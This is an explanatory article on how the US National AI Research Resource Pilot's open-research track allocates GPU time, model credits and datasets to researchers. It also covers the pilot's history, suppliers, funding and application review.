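# NAIRR Open: how the US National AI Research Resource Pilot allocates computing power and AI models to researchers

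## What NAIRR Open is and why it was created

NAIRR Open is the part of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot that gives researchers free use of computers, AI models and datasets for open research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic science and engineering at universities, launched the pilot in January 2024 and leads it. The pilot is a trial version of the full NAIRR, which is planned as permanent national infrastructure for researchers across the country. In most cases, researchers have to apply. Successful applicants receive time on another organization's computers, or credit with a company that sells access to its models, rather than cash.

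### The shortage behind it

Most modern AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first designed to draw images but also suit the arithmetic in neural networks. Training a model means running a lot of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch, which can occupy hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Studying a model that someone else has trained takes less computing power, but the larger models still don't fit on the single GPU in a laboratory workstation.

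Computing use is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a group that keeps eight GPUs busy for a week uses 1,344 GPU-hours. An allocation gives researchers use of these resources for a fixed period. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists some allocations as computing time and others as credits or tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies meter their models). An allocation includes no research money, so a professor who wins one still needs a grant from elsewhere to pay the students who will use it.

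Few universities own enough GPUs for leading-edge AI research. In a brochure about the program, NSF describes the necessary computing power, data and expertise as increasingly out of reach for most colleges and universities. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final report of the NAIRR Task Force, the expert group that designed the resource, found that access to computing and data was concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories. The task force linked this to a "brain drain" of researchers from universities to a few corporations. It also worried that the field drew on too narrow a range of people. Of the AI doctorates that US residents earned in 2020, 7 percent went to Hispanic graduates and 2 percent to Black graduates. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about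 $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell.

Those figures on people and money are consistent with a computing shortage but don't measure it, since doctorates and company formation depend on much more than GPUs. The Task Force came closer to measuring the need when it set a capacity target. It wanted the NAIRR to open with 48 to 60 million hours on four-GPU servers, or roughly 190 to 240 million GPU-hours. That would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 server-hours each, or give 25,000 people the same amount and leave enough for up to 40 teams a year to tackle a problem the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One GPT-3-sized project would therefore use as much computing as about 625 ordinary users. The Task Force wanted to triple the capacity by the end of the second year. Today's leading models take far more computing to train than GPT-3 did.

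### From task force to pilot

In *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates traces the plan, which predates ChatGPT, to a letter to the research community about the urgent need for national AI infrastructure. Congress then passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form a task force to judge whether such a resource was feasible and plan it. Twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organizations, started work in June 2021. They held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 outside experts and delivered their final report in January 2023.

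The task force proposed that universities, national laboratories and companies each run their own machines, rather than that the government build one giant computer. A non-governmental operator would connect these machines through a single website, with one login and common rules for allocating computing time. A majority of the members wanted NSF to house the project, which the task force expected to cost $2.6 billion over six years.

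In this design, the name NAIRR-Open, written with a hyphen, had a narrower meaning than it has now. It referred to one of two security zones. NAIRR-Open would prioritize ease of access and follow the practices of academic supercomputing, including those of ACCESS, NSF's general program for allocating time on university machines. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected material, such as health records, under stricter controls.

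The Task Force expected the full NAIRR to take about two years to build, even if Congress funded it promptly. In a boxed aside, it also suggested that the government could run a pilot in the meantime, which would fund extra time on existing machines, invite researchers to apply for it, and close once the full NAIRR was running. NSF's pilot closely resembles that proposal. The main difference is that the Task Force pictured the full resource being built at the same time. When NSF launched the pilot, the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize the full NAIRR, was still a bill. IBM, one of the launch partners, argued for the bill in its launch-day statement.

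President Joe Biden ordered the pilot before Congress acted. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. In section 5.2, he gave NSF's director 90 days to launch a pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force" (Federal Register, 2023). The agencies that NSF picked as partners had 45 days to report what they could contribute.

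NSF launched the pilot on January 24, 2024, four days before the deadline, with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. In NSF's announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, officials called the pilot a proof of concept "to ignite the level of investment needed" for the full NAIRR, so it was partly meant to attract funding. The American Institute of Physics reported that the pilot was planned to last two years.

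### The four focus areas

NSF divided the pilot into four focus areas. At the launch, it named leaders only for NAIRR Secure. The other leaders in this table and the names in the last column are those NSF gives today.

| Focus area in 2024 | What it does | Who leads it | Closest match today |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Open | Gives open research access to AI resources through a central portal and coordinated allocations | NSF | NAIRR for Research |
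| NAIRR Secure | Supports research that needs privacy and security protections | National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy | NAIRR Secure |
| NAIRR Software | Gets software, platforms and tools to work together across the pilot's machines | NSF | NAIRR Data and Models |
| NAIRR Classroom | Handles education, training, user support and outreach | NSF | NAIRR Classroom |

NAIRR for Research has recognizably the same purpose as NAIRR Open, although NSF's current page does not describe it as a new name for NAIRR Open. Both work through the portal and "coordinated allocations". NSF has dropped the word "open" from the description and added collaboration with private-sector partners.

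The "open" in NAIRR Open is better read in the Task Force's sense, as research that can go ahead without a secure enclave. It never meant open-source. NSF's slides on the pilot's organization, *NAIRR Pilot*, list access to closed commercial models among the partners' contributions. A team that wants to train a model on public satellite images belongs with NAIRR Open, a team that wants to train one on patients' records belongs with NAIRR Secure, and an instructor who needs computing for a course belongs with NAIRR Classroom. Some of the portal's resources, such as open datasets and open models, need no application, but computing time and access to certain companies' models do.

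Researchers who apply will probably not see the name "NAIRR Open" on the application route they choose. Documents from 2024 use that name, but NSF's current page uses "NAIRR for Research", and the application route for much the same thing is called "Research Resources". UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for scientists at the University of California, Riverside, describes Research Resources as allocations for full studies that typically last 12 months. They are the main way to get what NSF set up NAIRR Open to provide. The guide also describes "Startup Projects", which last up to three months and are for testing code.

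The overlap also explains why figures for NAIRR Open alone are scarce. Researchers and teachers use the same portal, and NSF usually reports one total for the whole pilot. In September 2026, NSF reported a total of over 800 research projects. The same month, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gave a total of about 900 research teams and educators. At least some of those educators belong to NAIRR Classroom, and the 800 projects may include work under NAIRR Secure, so neither number can be used as a count for NAIRR Open alone.

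### How the pilot outlasted the order that created it

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), along with a letter in which Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress that March. By then he had also signed a second order, which dealt only with AI. In it he told three of his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and he told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American "dominance" in AI (Federal Register, 2025). He did not mention the NAIRR, but the review plainly covered the pilot, which NSF had launched on Biden's instruction.

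NSF had launched the pilot a year before Biden's instruction to do so was withdrawn, so the withdrawal did not by itself close it down. The planning behind the pilot also rested on a statute, which no president can revoke. When the House Science Committee (2026) briefed its members for a hearing that January, it traced the work to the 2020 Act, a law from Trump's first term, instead of to Biden's order. It described the Act's task force as exploring the feasibility of a NAIRR pilot, but Congress had asked about the full resource, and the task force itself suggested the pilot.

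The administration had stated its own view six months earlier, in the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, an archive copy of which is available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens with praise for the rescission of Order 14110, but a few pages later it contains three recommendations that rely on the pilot Biden had ordered. All three appear under the heading of open-source and open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. The administration reasoned that academics need such models for rigorous experiments and also need large-scale computing, which cloud companies tend to sell on long contracts "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". The Task Force had reached a similar diagnosis, though the administration shared few of its other concerns.

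The first recommendation was to use the pilot, with industry and other agencies, to help create a financial market for computing time, like the spot and forward markets for commodities. The second was to bring more of the leading technology companies' computing, models and data into the pilot. The third was to lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability". None of the three included a funding amount.

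Brian Stone, who was then performing the duties of NSF's director, responded with a statement in which NSF promised the "next phase" of the NAIRR within weeks. It came on September 2, 2025, when NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for proposals to run a permanent operations center, with a deadline of February 4, 2026. Government Executive (2026) gives January 2026 as the pilot's original expiry date, so NSF had to keep the pilot going to avoid a gap in service, and it did. On January 22, 2026, two days before the pilot's second anniversary, Maytal Dahan of the Texas Advanced Computing Center was still showing researchers how to get access. The pilot is now passing its work to the operations center, which NSF announced in September 2026.

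The NAIRR's stated goals have changed. The Task Force wanted it to spur innovation, increase diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. NSF still lists four goals in that order, and the wording of the first and third has mainly become longer. The second is now to expand the AI workforce and train the next generation of researchers and educators, and the fourth is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". Boston University's summary of the September 2025 call for proposals already uses this wording, so the goals had changed by then. They may have changed in stages, because NSF's undated brochure pairs the new second goal with a different fourth one, "public trust in AI".

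The second change is the larger departure. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR's operator to build diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility into everything it did. In late 2024 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, was still praising the pilot for "channeling the United States' unique diversity". In the order that revoked Executive Order 14110, Trump also told agencies to end what he called "radical DEI ideology". The fourth goal's new wording matches a research priority in the Action Plan, which has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. The operations center has since taken up another White House theme, with its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, telling Bruch that the center aligns with the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

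It is harder to tell how much the new wording has changed who gets help. In mid-2026, NSF's page still listed OpenAI's offer of model access for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions, and Anthropic's offer for ten researchers working on climate change. Both pledges date from the pilot phase and may no longer be in use.

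## Who supplies the computers and models, and who pays

The pilot relies on federally funded machines, most of them at universities, and on companies and non-profits that donate computing time, software or access to their models. NSF does not operate any of the computers itself. The pilot also points researchers to open datasets and models, which they can download without applying.

### Federally funded machines

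In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the federally supported machines open to pilot projects, and the table shows the main ones with GPUs. Most of these machines use GPUs from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. NVIDIA's H100 is the faster successor to its A100, and both are built for data centers. Vista's Grace Hopper units each combine an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor.

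| Machine | Who runs it | H100-class GPUs | Other GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) | 608 | – |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 | – |
| Expanse | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 208 V100s |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 264 V100s |
| Anvil | Purdue University | 80 | 64 A100s |
| Delta | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | – | 400 A100s, 400 A40s |
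| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | – | 360 A100s |
| Frontera | TACC | – | 360 RTX 5000s |
| Lonestar6 | TACC | – | 48 A100s |

The H100-class chips total 1,360, almost half of them in Vista. Pilot projects get only part of that capacity because the machines also serve other users. In *Investing in the Future of Research*, Johnson puts the pilot's share of the two Illinois machines, Delta and DeltaAI, at 2.6 million GPU-hours a year, measured in A100 equivalents. That is about what 300 A100s would produce running day and night. Delta has 400 A100s and DeltaAI has 456 faster chips, so pilot projects get less than half of the two machines' combined capacity.

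NSF bought 492 GPUs at three centers specifically for the pilot. It gave the San Diego center $5.3 million to add 136 H100s to Expanse, or about $39,000 per GPU, including storage and two years of operation. It paid for 84 H100s at Purdue, although Dahan and colleagues list only 80. It also paid for 208 Grace Hopper units and 64 H200s in Illinois. H200s are similar to H100s but have more memory. They do not appear in the January 2026 list, so the total of 1,360 probably leaves out some of the new chips.

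Researchers can try hardware from several of NVIDIA's competitors. Pittsburgh's Neocortex has two Cerebras CS-2 systems, each built around a single chip the size of a dinner plate, and San Diego's Voyager has 42 servers with eight Intel Gaudi processors apiece. The Department of Energy's testbed at Argonne National Laboratory has another CS-2 and AI machines from SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. The department also pledged time on its Summit supercomputer. Most of the 13 agencies that work with NSF on the pilot contribute data, software tools or expertise instead of computing time.

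### What the pilot adds to ACCESS

Researchers could get time on several of these machines through ACCESS before the pilot existed, and they still can. They don't need a research grant to apply. Even some of the hardware that NSF bought for the pilot is available through ACCESS. Johnson reports that Purdue offers Anvil's new H100s through both programs, so for a scientist who only wants GPU time on Anvil, the pilot is mostly a second way to apply for it.

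The larger difference between the pilot and ACCESS is in private contributions. Katie Antypas directs NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds shared research computing and oversees the pilot. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) described ACCESS as coordinating traditional supercomputers and the pilot as adding companies' resources, AI models, datasets and collaborations. By the end of March 2025, government agencies had provided resources to 266 pilot projects and industry to 172, with some projects counted in both groups. The largest computing awards came from work with industry and the Department of Energy.

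The 172 are stronger evidence than the 266 that the pilot gave researchers something new. ACCESS allocates NSF-funded machines, so some of the 266 might have received the same machine time through it, but it has no donated model credits to give.

### What companies and non-profits have promised

NSF lists 28 non-governmental partners and what each pledged. The next table covers the offers most useful to researchers who need computing or models, and shows how Dahan and colleagues listed them in January 2026.

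| Supplier | Pledge | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in total, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud | DGX Cloud on pause |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, with access to leading models | Listed |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours, with storage and staff time | Listed |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards a foundation model for science | Listed |
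| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects | On pause |
| Google | Colab notebook licenses, Kaggle resources and Data Commons | Google Cloud Platform on pause |
| Cerebras | Up to four exaFLOPS of AI computing (four billion billion calculations per second) | Listed |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 for minority-serving colleges | Listed |
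| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for ten climate researchers | Listed |
| Groq | Access to its fast model-serving chips for up to ten teams | Listed |
| Hugging Face | 100 computing grants for running and testing models | Listed |
| OpenMined | Privacy tools and up to $500,000 in cloud credits | Listed |

Most of the other partners offer narrower support. Vocareum pledged $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students. Datavant pledged $2.6 million, largely in tools for linking health records without exposing them. Palantir and the Regenstrief Institute also support NAIRR Secure. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, promised $500,000 in computing, staff time and expertise. AMD and Intel help researchers use their chips. Databricks, Lexset and Weights & Biases supply software, and SambaNova hosts models that researchers can adapt. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's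 offer of supercomputer time is still marked as "proposed". The remaining four, Ai2, IBM, Meta and MLCommons, mainly contribute open models, datasets and tests.

Only seven of the 28 pledges have a dollar value. Those seven total about $57 million, of which NVIDIA and Microsoft account for $50 million. A company that donates cloud credits sets their price, and its own cost may be much lower, so the total is not equivalent to $57 million in public spending.

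Gifts measured in hours are easier to compare with what NSF buys. Voltage Park specifies in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that its million hours are on H100s. Expanse's 136 new H100s would have to run continuously for about ten months to supply that many hours. Based on what NSF paid for those chips and their first two years of operation, a million hours would cost roughly $2.2 million. The gift is large for a single research group, but it would not sustain a national program for long.

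In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed three of the pilot's six cloud services under the heading "On Pause": NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform. The same three had been on pause in September 2025. Dahan and colleagues gave no reason for the pauses and no return date. NVIDIA's pause appears the most serious because DGX Cloud makes up $24 million of the $57 million, but it is unclear how much of that researchers had already used. Google had pledged Colab, Kaggle and Data Commons, which are not quite the same as the paused Google service. In mid-2026 NSF still described all three companies' pledges on its website, but as commitments from the pilot phase, so the descriptions do not show that the paused services had come back.

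### Datasets and models that need no application

Several agencies contributed data that they were already publishing or about to publish. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration offered datasets from its open data program, and the Department of Agriculture offered its 2022 Census of Agriculture. NASA, the US Geological Survey and the patent office also supply data for training AI models. Among the private partners, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, began by contributing Dolma, which NSF describes as the largest open dataset for training language models. Amazon points researchers to more than 500 open datasets, which are separate from the cloud credits it paused. IBM offers data and benchmarks for testing AI safety, along with models for subjects such as chemistry.

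Collecting all this in one place helps, but the pilot did not create most of it. NSF has also tried to add data that researchers could not easily get before. It asked them to propose datasets and reported in a later bulletin that it had chosen ten. According to Antypas, researchers had told the agency that a shortage of large datasets in their fields held them back, along with the work of cleaning data and moving it between machines. An open dataset does not solve the last two problems, and someone still has to store it and find the GPUs to train on it.

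### What each side gains and risks

Companies contribute to the pilot voluntarily, and they give NSF resources it could not buy as hardware, such as Claude and OpenAI's closed models, which no university can install on its own supercomputer. Antypas concluded after the first year that the partnership gave researchers a "much richer array of resources" than a purely public program would. Antypas's office runs the pilot, so this is not an outside judgment, but industry's part in the largest awards supports it. At that point researchers were using 80 percent of the partners' resources, so a fifth was idle more than a year after the launch.

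OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analyzing private data, argues in *Two Years In* that some offers go unused because researchers need training and continued help as well as a portal that lists the resources. The pilot now has a "Deep Partnerships" track, in which a supplier works closely with a few chosen teams. This should make better use of unfamiliar tools, though each project takes more of the supplier's time.

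Companies have their own reasons to give. Microsoft presents its credits as part of a commitment to broaden AI research beyond industry. Voltage Park, a smaller company, advertises itself as the pilot's only "neocloud" partner, a term for cloud companies that specialize in AI computing. Donors also get future customers who have learned on their products. NVIDIA's pledge includes workshops and boot camps, and Microsoft offers researchers the chance to work with its scientists. Donors take some risk, since a team with free OpenAI credits for safety research may publish unflattering findings about OpenAI's models.

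The main risk for NSF is that a donor can stop contributing. NSF gave the San Diego center a grant to support researchers on DGX Cloud, so public money paid for staff to support a service that NVIDIA supplied voluntarily and that was later paused. A research group has less room to adjust, because moving an unfinished project to another cloud can mean rewriting code and copying large amounts of data.

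Donors can also influence which research goes ahead. OpenAI's larger offer covers safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and Anthropic's covers climate change, so an equally good linguistics project fits neither. Companies also sit on the committee that matches approved projects to resources. Dahan and colleagues explain that applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but anyone who wants a company's resources has to let companies see the proposal.

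### What the government spends

The Task Force's estimate of $2.6 billion over six years for the NAIRR averages about $433 million a year. NSF has spent far less than that on the pilot. Its whole Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure spent $249 million in 2025, spread over about 380 awards (NSF, 2026), up from about $245 million the year before. That money pays for supercomputers, networks, software and training across all the sciences, so the pilot's share must be smaller, and even the full amount is less than three-fifths of the Task Force's yearly average.

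Outside that budget, NSF is using its construction account to pay for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a supercomputing project led by TACC with a total cost of about $457 million. Vista is the first phase. NSF expects the full facility to start operating in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, told Bruch that the facility would provide the computing that NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale", but did not give a figure for their share.

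The budget requests have been more supportive of the NAIRR than of NSF as a whole. For 2026, NSF promised to keep supporting the pilot as a proof of concept. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promised to help move the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage". The same request would cut NSF's AI funding by about a third, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. The AI chapter gives no separate amount for the NAIRR, so it is unclear whether its funding would grow despite the cut.

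Congress may not agree to the cut. It rejected a similar one the year before, when the administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The 2027 request for NSF is again about $4 billion.

### The CREATE AI Act

Congress has also not passed the CREATE AI Act, the bill to authorize the full NAIRR. Members of both parties first introduced it in July 2023, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in 2025. Senators introduced a new version on April 29, 2026, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0 and sent it to the full House. Members added a requirement that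 the NAIRR's resources be able to work together.

The unanimous vote is a good sign for the bill, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that under the House bill, federal agencies and industry would supply the funding through donations, with no new appropriations. The law would make the NAIRR harder for a later administration to close, but the resource would still depend on the kind of voluntary giving that the pilot already uses, and three cloud suppliers had recently paused.

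### The operations center

NSF's clearest financial commitment to the NAIRR after the pilot is a five-year, $35 million award for the NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC), which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with TACC. The center will build a single national portal, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and gradually take over jobs that separate teams now do for the pilot.

In its call for proposals, NSF ruled out using the award to buy or operate the machines that researchers run their projects on. It also barred the center from running competitions to choose and fund resources. This keeps San Diego and TACC, which both run machines in the pilot, from judging their own competitors. Under these rules, any new GPUs have to come from separate NSF awards, other agencies or donors.

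NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months and agree on further milestones. Continued funding depends on the results, NSF's priorities and whether money is available. The center can apply for another five years.

### Regional hubs

The newest program has more money, but NSF is again leaving others to supply the computing. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), published on July 31, offers about $100 million to groups of universities and encourages them to bring in state governments, companies and philanthropies. NSF expects to fund about ten hubs, at $4 million to $12 million each over five years, with no more than one in any state or multi-state region.

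NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff, and training for faculty. Each group must find all the money for its own computers, data and software, and show that it has or is acquiring them. NSF says NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support participants. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that regional partners could together reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone.

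If the approach works, $100 million in federal money could bring in far more computing than it would buy directly. OpenMined cites Empire AI, a state-based consortium, as a leading example of this approach. But a hub needs a backer before it can apply, and the places with the least computing may also have the fewest donors. NSF offers planning grants to groups that need more time, and it asks every hub to explain how it will reach smaller institutions and community colleges.

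The hubs may not add much to the NAIRR's supply either. NSF expects them to engage with the NAIRR and share resources, but it does not set aside a fixed portion of their machines for researchers elsewhere. The first applications were due on November 4, 2026, and the next are due in November 2027.

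## How a request becomes an allocation

Researchers receive computing time and model credits if their requests pass a review and are then matched with a supplier that has room for them. According to the NAIRR Pilot's governance page, the pilot's Allocations Working Group manages requests and awards, organizes the reviews and coordinates reports on how much computing each project uses. A separate office of federal officials sets the policies.

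### From a single round to a rolling call

NSF and the Department of Energy opened the first call for requests when the pilot began in January 2024, with a deadline of March 1 (Dillon, 2024). The call covered a limited set of advanced computers, and NSF promised a broader one that spring for everything the partners had contributed. Projects were supposed to last no more than six months.

The agencies gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase that echoes the title of Biden's executive order. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for this round list five aims:

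- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- defending models against adversarial attacks, meaning inputs designed to make them fail
- keeping models in line with societal values and safety guarantees

Healthcare, the environment, infrastructure and AI education came second.

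On May 6, 2024, the two agencies announced the first 35 projects, according to AIwire's *Happening Now*. The same day, they opened the broader call, which has monthly reviews instead of a single deadline. Its projects can last 12 months. The 2024 version, reproduced in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, has 13 focus areas. One covers AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, and others include cancer treatment, manufacturing and climate.

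By September 2025 the organizers had cut the list to six. The first combines AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". The others are automation and design, research with sensitive data, combining AI with simulations, open-source AI, and training the workforce.

The current list of six areas no longer mentions bias, societal values or safety, as the first call did, and no longer includes health and climate as separate subjects. The practical effect may be small. A team studying how a language model reaches its answers fits the current list about as well as it fitted the first call, and a cancer project can still qualify as scientific discovery. The organizers will also consider work outside the six areas, though only "secondarily".

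The call stays open until the pilot ends or its resources run out. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, still listed it in August 2026. When NSF announced the operations center a month later, it pointed researchers to the existing opportunities and announced no new rules for requests. The process will probably change, because NSF had asked bidders for the center how they would handle allocations and transition from the pilot's current website. Bruch also says the center will provide "clear processes for requesting and using services."

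### Who can apply

Everyone on a project has to work through an eligible organization in the United States, and the research must involve AI. Universities, non-profits, federal agencies and laboratories, and state, local and tribal agencies are eligible. Startups and small businesses are eligible only if they have a federal grant. Graduate students can apply with a letter from their faculty adviser. Only a few resources require US citizenship. Applicants must use an institutional email address, since the organizers won't consider a request from a Gmail account.

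Researchers who already have a grant are better placed to get an allocation, although Dahan and colleagues promise equitable access regardless of an applicant's funding sources. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the organizers expect applicants to have research funding already. Researchers whose work has not passed a funder's merit review can apply, but they face an additional review of its scientific merit.

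### The three-page proposal

The proposal is limited to three pages, with a CV and references attached separately. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a training session for applicants, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) suggested spending at least a page on the scientific goal and about a page on the computing, storage and other resources needed. The rest covers who is on the team and what help they need from the supplier's staff. Applicants should be ready to start immediately. One common mistake is to write the request like a grant proposal, which has a different audience.

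At least two reviewers read each request, and the number depends on its size and complexity. Many are volunteers, whom the organizers recruit through the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page. They apply six criteria:

1. Does the project fit the focus areas?
2. Is it ready to start, and likely to make progress soon?
3. Is the technical approach feasible?
4. Does the team need what the pilot offers?
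5. Does the team have relevant knowledge and experience?
6. Has the team justified the amount it wants?

None of the six criteria directly covers how important the research is. Reviewers check that the science is sound, but the organizers seem to rely largely on earlier merit reviews, which explains the extra check for researchers without one. The fifth criterion is harder for newcomers. Michael and Middelkoop warn applicants to show experience at a similar scale, and a group that has never had access to a large machine may not have any.

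### Two model requests, and one weak one

A team can request any amount, so the sixth criterion matters a lot. Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer's job to grading a math problem, in which every step has to make sense. In an example they label "Excellent", a team wants to train a model 200 times in different configurations and reports that one training run in earlier work took about 500 GPU-hours on A100s. In this table, the A100-hours are the number of runs multiplied by 500, and the other figures come from the request.

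| Task | Training runs | A100-hours needed | GPU-hours requested | Gaudi-hours requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 40 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Generalizability | 40 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Efficient transformers | 100 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Scalability tests | 20 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 200 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

A single A100 would take more than 11 years to do all this. The team proposes to split the work between GPUs on Purdue's Anvil and the Intel Gaudi processors in San Diego's Voyager. At the A100 rate, the 50,000 GPU-hours on Anvil cover half of the runs. The other half would need another 50,000 A100-hours, but the team asks for only 25,000 hours on Voyager.

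The total therefore works only if a Gaudi processor trains this model twice as fast as an A100. This is an inference, because the team reports a twofold speed-up for H100s but gives no figure for Gaudi. If Gaudi processors were only as fast as A100s, the request would cover 150 runs instead of 200. The omission is surprising in a model answer, because Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants to state their assumptions. The request also departs from the NAIRR Pilot's FAQ, which recommends choosing a single resource unless the project specifically needs several.

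Still, it is much better than the example they criticize, in which a team asks for 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. That would occupy all 48 A100s on Lonestar6, the machine the team wants, for two months. As evidence, the team cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, which add up to less than 6,000. It never says how many experiments it plans to run, so a reviewer can't tell whether it needs that much time.

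The other "Excellent" request is for model credits. A team that runs an online data portal wants to add features based on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It expects to use 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. The input costs $250 and the output $1,125, or $1,375 a month. The slide lists $1,335 a month, which the team rounds to $16,000 a year. The correct yearly total is $16,500, so the credits would run out about 11 days early.

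The usage estimate may be a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The team says about a million people use the portal each month and make several queries each. The request works out to 125 tokens per person per month, or roughly 100 words for all of a person's questions and answers. The estimate makes sense if only a small fraction of visitors would use the AI features, but the team doesn't say so.

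### Matching

Requests that pass review go to a matching committee with a representative from every resource provider. Applicants can name the resource they want or select "Choose for me", which does not affect their chances. The committee can change the resource, the amount or both, based on the reviewers' recommendations or on availability. If a team's first choice is too busy, the organizers move the project to one or more other resources that can meet its needs "to the extent possible". A team that asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine could therefore receive 30,000 on another, and might have to adapt its code.

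Company representatives can read the reviews of requests in their resource category as well as the proposals, so a cloud company may learn what outside experts consider a project's weak points. A confidentiality agreement bars all reviewers and committee members from sharing proposals or reviews. In the first call, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out proprietary information.

Applicants who want only government machines can opt out of this by ticking a box on the form, though the organizers warn that doing so can make a match harder to find.

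The representatives' role is to make sure that each project suits their resource, but the call does not give them an explicit veto. Some suppliers have wanted more involvement. OpenMined complained that in the first year it had little chance to talk to applicants before decisions, and that some proposals were rejected "without clear recourse". It reported significant improvements in the second year.

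### How long it takes

The organizers have given three different timetables for decisions. In the May 2024 version of the call, they promised teams that applied by the 15th of a month a decision by the end of that month. They soon changed this to the end of the following month, which was still the wording in August 2026. According to the training slides from September 2025 and January 2026, successful applicants hear "within 3 months".

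The last two can be reconciled because the wait depends on when a team applies. A team that applies on January 15 should have a decision by the end of February, about six weeks later. If it applies on January 16, it may have to wait more than ten weeks, until the February round ends in late March. Three months leaves a little extra time for delays. Dahan and colleagues call the 15th a "soft deadline", so a request that is a day late may still get into the earlier round.

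Onboarding, in which the supplier sets up the team's access, takes another one to three weeks. A team can therefore expect to wait two to four months before starting work, and the model it planned to study may no longer be the latest by then.

### Start-up projects and deep partnerships

The start-up route is much faster. A team fills in an online form, can attach one page of explanation, and gets a review within two weeks. The allocation covers one resource for up to three months, and its size is capped. Teams can use it to set up their software, measure how long a small job takes and work out how much a full project would need. This partly solves the newcomers' problem, because a group without a large machine can use a start-up project to produce the evidence reviewers want. The team in the first model request could also have used one to measure speed on Gaudi.

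Since January 2026 the pilot has also offered "sandboxes", isolated environments where people can experiment before they plan a project.

In a deep partnership, the supplier sets its own topics, deadlines and project lengths. For example, the University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) told researchers that Microsoft would support up to three projects on drug discovery, new materials, chip design or other scientific problems. Each would get up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, along with help from Microsoft's experts and access to its Discovery research platform. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* is less clear about whether the $3.5 million was for each project or for all of them.

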